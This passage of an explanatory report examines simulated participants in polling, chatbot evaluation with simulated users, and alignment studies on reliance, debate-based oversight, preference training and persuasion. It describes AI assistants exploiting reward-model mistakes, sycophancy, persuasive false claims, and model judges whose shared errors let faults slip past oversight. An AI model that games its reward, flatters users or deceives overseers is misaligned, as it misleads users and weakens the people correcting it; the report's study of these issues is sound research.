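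A published reply, *AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, calls this critique "correct but incomplete". It argues that language models can also make research on diverse groups more practical. For example, a team might use one to translate a questionnaire. This is a good reason to use language models in research, but not to use them in place of participants.

### How a simulation became a poll

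In March 2026, the think tank Heartland Forward published its *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), which reported that 88% of Americans view maternal mortality as a serious problem and that nearly 60% of "respondents" had experienced complications in pregnancy or childbirth or were close to someone who had. The start-up Aaru had simulated thousands of people to produce the answers, and no human was polled. The release explained the simulation below the findings and claimed that Aaru's method, unlike traditional polling, was not subject to bias.

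On March 19, Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026) reported "new findings by Aaru" that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses. The original story didn't say the findings were simulated. Axios later added that Aaru is "an AI simulation research firm", but still called the results findings. The release put trust at 52.6% for physicians and 52.1% for nurses, so a three-point error could have turned either majority into a minority. On March 31, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026) attributed the 88% figure to the think tank's research and, as of May, didn't mention a simulation.

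The week after the first story, the poll-averaging website 50+1 (2026) announced that it would exclude any poll with simulated respondents, even if it also included real ones. Its main reason was that polls are a way of talking to people. It also argued that averaging polls works partly because different pollsters make different mistakes, which tend to cancel. Simulations draw on similar sources, so they are more likely to share mistakes.

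In April, Leif Weatherby and Benjamin Recht wrote that "prediction is not the point of polling" in a New York Times essay, which The Straits Times reprinted as *It's called 'silicon sampling' and it's going to ruin public opinion polling*. Heartland Forward's maternal health project later commissioned another poll, which surveyed 1,001 registered voters in July. According to Axios' *Poll* (2026), 77% said that maternal health in America needs to improve. The question was different, so this result can't confirm or refute the simulated 88%.

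Some organizations have published polls they made up without even running a simulation. In August, a firm called Median Strategies confessed to faking survey results in two election races, according to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026). A second organization admitted to producing fake polls in October, according to the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026). Someone who sees only a percentage can't tell whether a pollster measured it, simulated it or made it up.

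### What pollsters must now disclose

AAPOR's members amended their code of ethics in June 2026. Under AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), only human beings count as participants or respondents. The code doesn't forbid simulated samples, but researchers who publish one must:

- avoid calling data created through AI a "poll" or "survey"
- state that AI generated the sample or, if people also took part, that not all participants were human
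- describe how they generated the responses
- give the number of human responses
- explain what they used AI for and how people checked its output, or say that this is unknown
- acknowledge the limitations of the AI tools

Researchers must disclose all this when they release the results and make a reasonable effort to keep it in one place. They must also correct misrepresentations of their data, including those made by sponsors, in a forum as similar as possible to the original one. If this code had been in force in March, Heartland Forward's title would have broken the rule on wording, and Aaru would have been expected to seek a correction.

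The rule for mixed samples is less clear. In its *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026), AAPOR told members that researchers shouldn't use these terms for AI-generated data "alone". Under the adopted code, the terms imply mainly human data. A study with a few simulated respondents could therefore apparently be called a poll if the researchers disclosed them, though 50+1 would exclude it.

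The code tells researchers to use suitable methods and not to overstate their confidence, but it sets no minimum level of accuracy. AAPOR expects all pollsters to follow it, but it is a professional pledge, not a law.

### Consent to being simulated

A persona with only an age, a region and a party doesn't describe anyone in particular, so nobody needs to consent to it. A digital twin is different because it uses one person's data to answer questions that person may never have seen.

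Roytburg (2026) reports that Aaru builds its simulated people from data such as credit card purchases, food-delivery orders and demographic records. She says it simulated all of the nearly two million voters in New York's mayoral primary and came within 2,000 votes of the final count. People who buy something with a credit card haven't agreed to let a company predict their votes. More accurate predictions would make this problem worse, because a reliable prediction about an identifiable person reveals a vote that the secret ballot is meant to keep private.

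AAPOR's code requires researchers to tell participants honestly how they will use identifiable information. For records collected for other purposes, it requires researchers to follow the law and the rules of the data's owner. The owner of card records, for example, may be the card company rather than the customer, so the code can permit a use the customer never agreed to.

Researchers who build digital twins from interviews can ask the interviewees directly for permission. They should say what kinds of questions the twin will answer, who will use it and how the person can withdraw. If someone declines to answer a question about abortion, asking her twin instead overrides her refusal. If a person withdraws, the researcher can simply delete a record that is only in a prompt, but withdrawal is much harder if the researcher has trained a model on the record.

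### What defenders can say

*AI polls are fake polls* acknowledges that ordinary polls also rest on models. Weatherby and Recht describe a 2016 experiment in which Nate Cohn of The New York Times gave five pollsters the same raw data, and their results covered a range of five points. But weighting only changes how much each person's answer counts. Suppose 30% of the Republicans and 70% of the Democrats in a survey support a policy. If the sample is 80% Republican and 20% Democratic, support is 38%, and weighting the parties equally raises it to 50%. No weighting by party can move the result below 30% or above 70%, whereas a simulation could give any figure. The distinction is less clear when pollsters use a model to fill in missing answers, so they should disclose how many they filled in.

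Pollsters never reach some people. Leaving out a group amounts to assuming that its members think like everyone else, and a simulation might estimate their views more accurately than that. But Smith reports that people who rarely or never use the internet were among those Pew's digital twins imitated worst. Even an accurate estimate wouldn't give these people a say, and it could give pollsters an excuse to stop trying to reach them.

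The best argument for replacing participants with models is that it can spare people from harm. Agnew and colleagues agree that the practical weaknesses of current models don't undermine this argument. One of the proposals they reviewed suggests simulating experiments on what to say to a suicidal person. If no ethics committee would allow the experiment on people, a simulation doesn't deprive anyone of the chance to take part. But if a crisis line adopts the advice that did best in the simulation without further checks, the risk passes from volunteers to callers who never agreed to it.

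### What to forbid and what to disclose

Some uses are wrong however accurate the simulation is. Presenting simulated answers as real people's answers deceives readers even if the reported percentages are correct. Companies shouldn't simulate an identifiable person using records she provided for another purpose unless she agrees. Where people have a right to be heard, as in a public consultation, organizers can use a simulation to prepare the discussion but not to replace it.

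For most market research, election forecasts and pilot studies, it is enough to disclose that a model produced the answers. Heartland Forward did disclose its method, but Axios readers saw the result without the explanation. The finding itself therefore needs to mention the model, as in "A model predicted that 88% of Americans would call maternal mortality a serious problem," which a journalist could safely copy.

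Crockett and Messeri's objection is about the narrowing of a whole science, which no single study causes, so neither a ban nor a label addresses it. Journals and funders would have to keep supporting studies of people who are expensive to reach and of behavior that doesn't fit into a text prompt.

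## Do simulated users behave like people talking to an AI system?

Simulated users often rank AI assistants in roughly the same order as people would, but they write differently from people and react differently to the assistant's replies. As a result, success and failure rates measured with simulated users can be far from those measured with real users.

A user simulator is a language model that plays the human in a conversation with the AI system being tested. The developer gives it a goal, such as returning a pair of shoes, and sometimes a description of the person. The simulator writes each message after reading the assistant's last reply, which a fixed script can't do.

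Developers want tests with many turns because some faults take time to appear. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) looked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in conversations with five replies each. In 94% of the failures it could locate, the clearest example came after the first reply. Long conversations with people are also expensive. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) spent about $10,000 on 909 human conversations and estimated that simulating them costs less than 3% as much.

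### What simulated users write

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) summarized what each user was trying to do in about 1,000 real chatbot conversations, then gave the same tasks to seven simulators. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. Six of the simulators were ordinary models given a prompt, and they wrote between 309 and 2,102 words. The seventh, a model trained on real users' messages, wrote 90. Simulated users also tended to give more praise, express more joy and reveal more about their relationships and plans.

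Liu and colleagues warn that tests with simulated users may make chatbots look better than they are, because a chatbot that receives a long, clear request doesn't have to work out what a vague one means.

### Success rates with real customers

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested this with τ-Bench, a widely used test of customer-service assistants. The assistant handles requests such as changing an order, and succeeds if the shop's database ends up exactly as it should and the customer has received all the necessary information. A language model normally plays the customer, but Seshadri and colleagues used people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria instead. The assistant was GPT-4o throughout.

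The study used 18 tasks, chosen by how often GPT-4o had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. GPT-4o had failed three of the tasks every time, succeeded once on another three, and so on up to three on which it had always succeeded. Its simulated success rate across all the tasks was therefore 50%, and its rate with American participants was close, at 45.2%. But the gap between the two rates averaged 15.1 points across the levels of difficulty. With participants, GPT-4o succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39% of the time on those where it had succeeded in three runs out of five.

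Some of this gap would appear even with a perfect simulator. A task that succeeds 20% of the time has about a one in three chance of failing five times in a row, so tasks chosen because they failed five times will usually succeed more often when retried. A fairer test would compare the human results with new simulated runs.

This problem affects every group of participants alike, so it doesn't explain why the simulation fit some groups worse than others:

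| Participants aged 18 to 34 | Average gap from the simulation, in points | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

Each group had only about 40 people, and the differences in success between countries could be due to chance. The difference between the two American dialects is more certain. Across all ages, the success rate was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American English. The average gap from the simulation was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second.

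The simulated customer had no particular dialect or nationality, so Seshadri and colleagues compared every group with the same simulated results. They showed that one generic customer can't represent all these groups, but didn't test whether a simulator would do better if its prompt described, for example, an older speaker of African American English.

GPT-4o's success rate across all 115 shopping tasks also depended on the simulator. It was 67% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who changed simulators between two tests could mistake this nine-point difference for an improvement in the assistant.

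### Why the ranking can still be right

*SimulatorArena* reports more encouraging results. Dou and colleagues had 107 people work with nine assistants, either on math problems or on documents such as emails and blog posts, and rate each conversation from 1 to 10. Simulated users then did the same tasks, and a language model rated the assistants. The researchers averaged the ratings within 27 groups, such as one assistant's conversations about emails, and compared the human and model averages using a rank correlation, which measures only how similarly they order the groups. The correlation was 0.77 for math and 0.70 for documents when each simulator had a detailed user profile, and 0.61 and 0.55 when it had none.

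The profiles described what the user knew or preferred and how they wrote, including grammar and message length. GPT-4o extracted each profile from the same conversation the simulator was supposed to imitate, so a developer with no real users yet couldn't get this information. In the document task, people gave similar ratings to every assistant except two weak ones, so part of the correlation may come from recognizing those two.

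The results of *SimulatorArena* and *Lost in Simulation* are compatible because a simulation can get the order right and the rates wrong, as in this invented example:

| Assistant | Success with people | Success with simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 62% |
| B | 45% | 66% |
| C | 55% | 71% |

The rank correlation is 1, although every simulated rate is at least 16 points too high. A company using these results would correctly pick C as the best of the three, but if it wanted at least 60% of its customers to succeed, it would wrongly conclude that all three were good enough.

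In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they compared people with their digital twins. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI replies two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of the Llama model side by side without knowing which was which. One was unmodified, one was fine-tuned on many people's ratings, one was also adapted to that person's own ratings, and one had a description of the person in its prompt. Each twin was GPT-4o given one person's demographics, values and wishes for how an AI should behave.

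After holding their own conversations, the twins ranked the four versions in the same overall order as the people did. But a twin picked its own person's favorite only 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Twins that instead read the person's actual conversations picked that favorite 40.1% of the time. The version a person ranked first was also the one that person had scored highest 68.8% of the time.

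The twins' choices depended heavily on the order in which they saw the conversations. They preferred the first conversation 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2% of the time, while people chose each position about equally often. Kirk and colleagues had randomized the order, so this bias cancelled out in the overall ranking.

### How simulated users react to the assistant

An assistant's behavior in a long conversation depends on how the user responds to it. Kirk and colleagues had a language model score each message from 1 to 10 for sycophancy and for relationship-seeking, which means acting like a friend. They then estimated how much a one-point increase in one side's score changed the other side's next message:

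| | People | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's sycophancy → user's | +0.057 | +0.057 |
| User's sycophancy → assistant's | +0.151 | −0.084 |
| Assistant's relationship-seeking → user's | +0.074 | −0.016 |
| User's relationship-seeking → assistant's | +0.139 | −0.084 |

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) cites this study as finding similar slopes for participants and their twins, but only the first of these four slopes is similar. Sycophancy, length and specific detail also increased the chance of a conversation being ranked first about as much for the twins as for people. But a developer who used the twins to test whether a flattering user makes an assistant more flattering would get the wrong answer, because the effect ran in the opposite direction from the one for participants.

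Huang studied what users do when an assistant disagrees with them, using real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Simulators wrote their own versions of the user's next message, and a language model judged whether each real or simulated message pushed back, for example by disputing the reply or insisting on the original claim. The main comparison covers 1,777 conversations, and the Claude models wrote messages for about 200 of them.

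| | Pushed back after a challenge | Pushed back after an endorsement | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 |

Luna pushed back equally often whether the assistant agreed or disagreed with it. Sonnet and Opus did respond to disagreement, but overall they pushed back more than twice as often as real users. A simulator can therefore match how real users respond to a change in the assistant's behavior but not how often they push back, or the reverse.

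The 12-point gap between Luna and real users may be somewhat exaggerated. Luna often answered a challenge by claiming that the assistant had misunderstood ("I meant ..."), which didn't count as pushing back. About half of these messages were a way of insisting, and counting them would reduce the gap to between 5 and 8 points.

Luna pushed back mostly when the assistant was wrong. After the assistant endorsed a user's claim, Luna objected 16% of the time if a language model judged the claim correct and 58% if it judged the claim incorrect. Real users objected 7% of the time when the claim was judged correct and 12% when it was judged incorrect. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees it happen. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, playing that user, refuted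 it. This resembles the over-accurate answers that simulated participants give to factual questions.

This is a serious problem for tests of sycophancy, which need a user who keeps insisting when the assistant is right. If the simulated user insists mainly when the assistant is wrong, an assistant that changes its answer is usually correcting a mistake. However, the result is exploratory and depends on a language model's judgment of who was right. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged 144 of the challenges, real users also challenged incorrect answers more often than correct ones, though the difference was still larger for Luna.

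Showing Luna how real users had reacted in similar conversations didn't help. When Luna was told to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, it responded to disagreement about as much as people did. But that instruction described the reaction Huang was measuring, so Luna may only have been following it.

### When a safety score depends on the simulator

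Each of the 500 scenarios in *FIGS* gives the simulated user a personality, a writing style and a plan for applying pressure over five messages. A language model scores the assistant for sycophancy and for calibrated validation, Pulipaka and colleagues' term for acknowledging the feelings the user has described without exaggerating them.

The researchers ran 100 scenarios of each type with three simulators. The percentages below are the assistants' failure rates. In the validation scenarios, the assistants had instructions to put accuracy first.

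| Assistant | Type of failure | DeepSeek V4 Flash as user | Gemma 4 as user | GPT-6 Astra as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Sycophancy | 42% | 38% | 42% |
| | Validation | 17% | 25% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Sycophancy | 67% | 70% | 72% |
| | Validation | 40% | 54% | 63% |
| GLM 5.3 | Sycophancy | 57% | 62% | 64% |
| | Validation | 10% | 12% | 31% |

Sycophancy rates barely changed, perhaps because the plan already specified most of the pressure. Validation failures rose sharply when Astra played the user, because it kept returning to painful feelings and so gave a detached assistant more chances to ignore them. The three assistants stayed in the same order on both scores, whichever model played the user.

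Pulipaka and colleagues compared these three simulators only with one another. The simulators agreed on sycophancy, so the result doesn't depend on which of them a developer uses, but the rate of sycophancy might still be different with real people.

### Finding a failure and estimating how common it is

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated users to look for harm. In one example, a student asks an assistant to choose between two courses for her and mentions an approaching deadline to get a direct answer. The example tests whether the assistant still encourages her to think about her own interests. The simulator's hidden goal is to make the assistant fail, and it applies specific kinds of pressure at set points in the conversation.

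Across 48,540 conversations, ten models avoided the harmful behavior in only 53.1% of the tests for harm. Most people aren't trying to make the assistant fail, so this result doesn't mean that 47% of real conversations contain such harm.

One simulated conversation is enough to show that a failure can happen, provided that a person could plausibly have written the user's messages and the assistant responded badly. A human reader can check both conditions. The simulated user doesn't have to be typical, and it doesn't matter if many other simulated users were unrealistic.

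To estimate how often the failure happens, the developer must also know how often people create the conditions for it:

failure rate = Σ (share of conversations with condition *c*) × (failure rate under condition *c*)

Suppose an assistant gives in 40% of the time when a user repeats a false claim four times, and 1% of the time otherwise. If the simulator always repeats the claim four times, the measured failure rate is 40%. If real users do so in 2% of conversations, the true rate is about 1.8%, and if they do so in 20%, it is 8.8%. Even at 1.8%, the assistant would fail in about 18,000 of every million conversations, so the simulation has revealed a problem worth fixing. But the developer can't determine the true failure rate from the simulation alone.

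The realism of simulated users matters much more when a simulation finds no failures. In *PRISM-X*, people brought up abortion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, while their simulated twins preferred subjects such as remote work and universal basic income. An assistant could handle every conversation with the twins well and still fail on subjects they never raised. Similarly, if some people would paste a password into a chat but no simulated user does, the test won't show whether the assistant warns them.

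Companies that want to predict how people will respond to security and privacy risks need realistic rates too. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 30 tests based on earlier human studies. One test examined whether people reveal more on a casual-looking website than on a formal one, and another whether they would exchange an anonymous $10 gift card for a trackable $12 one. The models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100, and newer or larger models didn't reliably do better.

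These scores are less impressive than they may look, because a simulation in which the website's design made no difference would score 50 on that test. On the tests of behavior, the score also rises with the size of the simulated effect, regardless of the size of the human effect. Under the published formula, a score above 95 requires the behavior to be more than 60 times as common in one condition as in the other. Some simulations scored above 95 when the prompt told the model to weigh privacy against convenience with limited attention, but such a score shows only that the simulated effect was large and in the right direction.

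Developers can use records of real conversations to estimate how often people insist, mention a crisis or share a secret, and weight the simulated results by those frequencies. But those records come from existing products, and people may behave differently with a new one. Simulated users also can't show how a conversation affects a person afterwards, such as whether she starts to rely on the AI's answers.

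## Which alignment studies need real human judgment?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. An alignment study needs real people when it aims to measure how people make judgments, what they trust or prefer, or how they change their minds. In other alignment studies, researchers use human judgment only to label what an AI system wrote, and a language model may be able to do the labeling instead.

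Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 medical answers, some of them wrong. The developer can use any accurate judge, including a model, to count the errors. But finding out how many of those errors patients would notice requires patients. A model that spots every error can't replace them, because it would also catch the errors they miss.

| Study type | What the researcher measures | Role of human judgment | What a simulation could contribute |
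|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling outputs | Whether an answer is false or breaks a rule | Tool | Most of the labels, if people check a random sample |
| Oversight and debate | How well people judge an AI system's claims when they have help | Object, unless a model will do the judging | Faults in the procedure, found before people try it |
| Reliance | How often people accept an AI system's answer without checking | Object | Wordings and situations worth testing |
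| Preference collection | Which answers people prefer | Object when the aim is to learn what people value, tool when it is to compare training methods | Cheap comparisons of training methods |
| Persuasion | How much a conversation changes beliefs or actions | Object | Arguments to test on people |
| Interface pilots | Whether people can follow the instructions and use the controls | Object, but the main study will expose many mistakes | Broken steps and ambiguous instructions |

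### Relying on an AI system's answer

In the 2025 study Rel-A.I., Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues showed 50 people only the start of an AI agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's". People then chose whether to use the answer or look it up themselves. The questions covered five subjects, including college mathematics and law, and the agent expressed strong, moderate or weak confidence. This gave 15 reliance rates, one for each combination of subject and confidence level.

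Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, put the same 90 questions to language models. In one of their two main tests, they calculated the probability that each of four models gave to relying on the answer. Mistral Small came closest to people. Averaged over the five subjects, the rates were:

| Agent's confidence | People relied | Mistral Small relied |
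|---|---|---|
| Strong | 87% | 43% |
| Moderate | 54% | 33% |
| Weak | 9% | 11% |

Mistral Small, like people, relied more on confident answers, but the difference in reliance between strongly and weakly confident answers was 32 points for the model and 77 for people. A developer who trusted this simulation would badly underestimate how readily people accept a confident answer.

Across the 15 combinations, Mistral Small's average error was 22.5 points. Its error in the differences between subjects averaged 8.3 points. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the human study would give an error of about 3.5 points on those differences, and that assuming the subject made no difference would give an error of 4.6 points, which is still lower than the simulation's.

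Describing different kinds of users in the prompt didn't solve the problem. In the other main test, which sampled the models' decisions, these descriptions reduced one model's error in reliance rates from 37.8 to 20.0 points but raised its error in the subject differences from 10.3 to 17.2.

However, the simulation did suggest an experiment that would be easy to run with people. When the researchers varied the agent's stated specialty, Mistral Small relied on confident answers 13.3 points more often if the specialty matched the question. Zhou's participants saw only matching specialties, so we don't know whether people would react the same way.

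This study tested only open models from 2024, with at most 72 billion parameters, on one short task in English, so a leading current model might do better. Zhou's team hadn't released individual participants' choices or a record of which wording went with which question, so Wang and Hu had to reconstruct the pairings. They also assumed that every choice was independent when they calculated the expected error of a human repeat. The real differences between subjects were mostly small, and the human data could establish the direction of only eight out of 30. The evidence against the simulation is therefore much stronger for the reliance rates than for the subject differences.

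### Debates before human and model judges

Research on scalable oversight asks how people can supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Early work tested people directly. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did better on difficult questions than either the assistant alone or people without help.

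In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Researchers often compare this with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods with human and model judges. The questions were about short science-fiction stories that the AI debaters could read but the judges could not.

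| Help for the judge | Human judges correct | Model judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

A researcher who used only the model judges would have ranked the methods correctly but misjudged how much each one helps. Consultancy improved people's accuracy by 18 points and the models' by only 6. Debate then added 10 points for people and 22 for the models, so its advantage over consultancy was more than twice as large with model judges.

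Khan and colleagues trained 30 judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions, so the judges weren't typical of the public. That selection is reasonable for estimating the accuracy of trained overseers, but would be wrong for a study of ordinary users. The researchers also collected 2,362 human judgments while still refining the procedure, compared with 953 in the final test. Simulated judgments might have replaced some of the earlier ones at little risk.

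*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics and logic, but used only models as judges. Debate again beat consultancy. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped little or not at all compared with letting the judge answer alone.

It is hard to tell whether this result applies to people. Kenton and colleagues suspect that their model judges had learned during post-training to answer questions directly and had little practice at judging debates. If so, that training partly explains the disappointing result, and human judges might benefit more from debate. The researchers list the absence of human judges as a limitation.

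Later experiments included people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human and AI judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and no text was hidden from them. About half of the people started with a false general belief about the topic. Most of the models could already answer correctly, so in some tests the researchers instructed them to hold a true belief half the time and a false one the other half.

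| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with assigned beliefs | 52% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2, with assigned beliefs | 52% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with assigned beliefs | 50% | 60% |

Testing a debate on a model that can already answer the question can't show whether the debate would inform a person who doesn't know the answer. Assigning the model beliefs lowers its starting accuracy, but it may then stick to a false belief because it is following the prompt. When Claude Sonnet 4 was assigned a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after the debates. Gemini 2.5 Pro's improvement was closer to that of human participants.

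The human result is weaker than the 16-point gain suggests. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged these debates, so their final accuracy of 58% has a margin of error of about 10 points and isn't clearly better than guessing.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) shows how a model can be a poor simulation of people because it judges claims more accurately than they do. The researchers recruited people with mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it, then had GPT-4o judge claims using personas with the same demographics and beliefs. After debates, people were right 70.1% of the time and the persona judges up to 78.5%. The researchers conclude that such judges could be useful for oversight, which is fair if the aim is to label claims correctly.

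But after debates, the persona judges gave the same answer as the people they were imitating only 66.1% of the time. Two judges with those accuracy rates would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated, because both are usually right. GPT-4o without personas was less accurate but agreed with people slightly more often, at 67.9%.

### Preferences and a missing training failure

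A reward model predicts human ratings during post-training. At first, training an assistant to score highly with the reward model makes people like the assistant's answers more. With too much training, the assistant exploits the reward model's mistakes, so its scores keep rising while people like its answers less. This failure is called overoptimization.

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, built a simulator that lets researchers study training on human preferences without paying people to compare answers. GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with the majority of three human raters about as often as another person did (65% and 66%), which made it an excellent substitute by the usual standard. But when GPT-4 supplied the preferences for both training and evaluation, overoptimization never appeared, so a researcher would have concluded that developers could safely train for much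 longer.

GPT-4's judgments were too consistent to stand in for people's. A single human judgment differed from the majority of three others about 35% of the time, while a single GPT-4 judgment differed from GPT-4's own majority only 10% of the time. Dubois and colleagues suspect that people's inconsistency makes the reward model less accurate, which leaves more mistakes for the assistant to exploit. They therefore created 13 simulated annotators from different models and prompts, and reversed 25% of their choices at random. With these changes, overoptimization appeared as it had with people, and the random reversals alone seemed to be enough to produce it.

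The researchers knew to add noise to GPT-4's preferences only because they had human data. This kind of simulator is therefore safer for studying a known failure than for finding out whether there are others.

The finished simulator was good at comparing training methods. Its ranking of the methods and models had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking, or 0.94 when the researchers counted only the models they had trained themselves. However, its noisy preferences were poor training data. The table shows how often people preferred each assistant's answers to those of a reference model:

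| Source of the preferences used in training | Preferred by people |
|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 44% |
| 13 simulated annotators with random reversals | 43% |
| GPT-4 with a single prompt | 50% |
| People | 55% |

Researchers should therefore use the noisy annotators to study how training on human preferences goes wrong, and the consistent annotator to build a better assistant cheaply.

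Neither is suitable for learning what different people value. Suppose 60% of users want short answers and 40% want long ones. Random reversals can reproduce the 60–40 split, but they treat the preference for long answers as a mistake and can't identify who holds it. The human data behind *AlpacaFarm* was also narrow. It came from 16 crowdworkers, chosen because they agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of test comparisons, and it covered simple instructions answered by a small model.

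### Persuading people and persuading models

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion, describes experiments in which models exchange arguments and other models or people judge how persuasive the arguments are. Experiments with simulated targets can record reported changes of opinion, but they can't measure whether people actually give money or keep their new opinions for months.

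Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured both of these things in people. Their four experiments included 6,923 participants, who had text conversations with AI systems or with human persuaders, among them world-champion debaters and professional canvassers. The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations about political issues. In the donation experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The figures below are differences from a control group that discussed something unrelated:

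| | AI systems | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude straight afterwards, in points out of 100 | 12.9 | 7.3 |
| Change in attitude 5 to 10 months later | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Extra donation, in pence | 21.3 | 6.6 |

The effects on attitudes shrank by at least 85%, and the human persuaders' lasting effect was too small to distinguish from zero. When participants got a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. Simulating only the conversation would have produced just the results in the first row.

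The AI systems' advantage probably came from how much information they could supply. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but about 12 when the researchers limited them to human speed and message length. With that limit, they were no more persuasive than debaters who had practiced against the AI.

Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and human participants were barely more likely to feel lied to when more of the claims were false. Simulated participants tend to know too many facts, so they may reject false claims that people accept. A developer who tested a dishonest assistant on simulated participants could therefore underestimate how dangerous it is.

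Simulations can still help researchers decide which arguments to test, since GPT-4 has predicted fairly well which messages work in survey experiments. Experiments with human participants also have limits. The volunteers in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments typically talked with a stranger for ten minutes or more, and people who would never agree to that may react differently.

### When the judge makes the same mistakes

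Simulated judges pose a problem specific to AI research. In an oversight study, unlike an opinion survey, the researcher uses one model in place of people to study another model. The two models may have learned the same falsehoods, since much of their training text may overlap, so the simulated judge can miss the errors the researcher is looking for.

In this invented example, an assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 20 wrong. A judge answers the same questions and flags every disagreement.

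| Judge | Judge's own errors | Agreement with the assistant | Assistant's errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model whose errors are unrelated to the assistant's | 20 | 68% | 16 of 20 |
| Model that shares 15 of the assistant's errors | 20 | 90% | 5 of 20 |
| Person whose errors are unrelated to the assistant's | 30 | 62% | 14 of 20 |

The person is the least accurate of the three judges but finds almost three times as many errors as the model that shares the assistant's mistakes. Without an answer key, the developer can see only the agreement column, where the worst judge has the best score.

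*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduces a measure of how much models' mistakes overlap. Model judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and the mistakes of more capable models overlapped more. Using a better judge may therefore not remove this bias, because a better judge can also be more similar to the model it is judging. Kenton and colleagues may have seen the same bias when their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than the researchers expected from its abilities.

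Adding copies of the same judge won't help much, because they make the same errors. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven models discuss the debates before giving a final answer. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels drawn from five different models, but not in panels of only Claude Sonnet 4. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference.

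Developers often save money by asking people to review only the answers on which models disagree. In the second row of the table, this would miss 15 of the 20 errors. People need to check a random sample that includes answers on which the models agree, as they do when researchers use a small human sample to correct a large simulated one.

Human judges can share blind spots with an assistant too. An assistant trained on human ratings may have learned to make the kinds of mistakes that raters overlook. People who didn't rate its training answers, especially experts in the subject, are a better check on such an assistant than more raters of the same kind.

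### If the overseers will be models

One could object that none of this matters because AI systems will soon produce far too much for people to review, so models will do most of the overseeing. For some studies, this is a good reason not to recruit people. If a company plans to have a certain model judge its assistant's work, that model's accuracy is the estimand, and testing the model measures it directly, without simulating a human.

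*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether debate helps a weaker model recognize correct answers in subjects where researchers can verify them, a question that doesn't depend on how people judge. It also points out that consultancy can look artificially bad when researchers force the consultant to defend an answer it wouldn't have chosen, and this doesn't depend on how people judge either.

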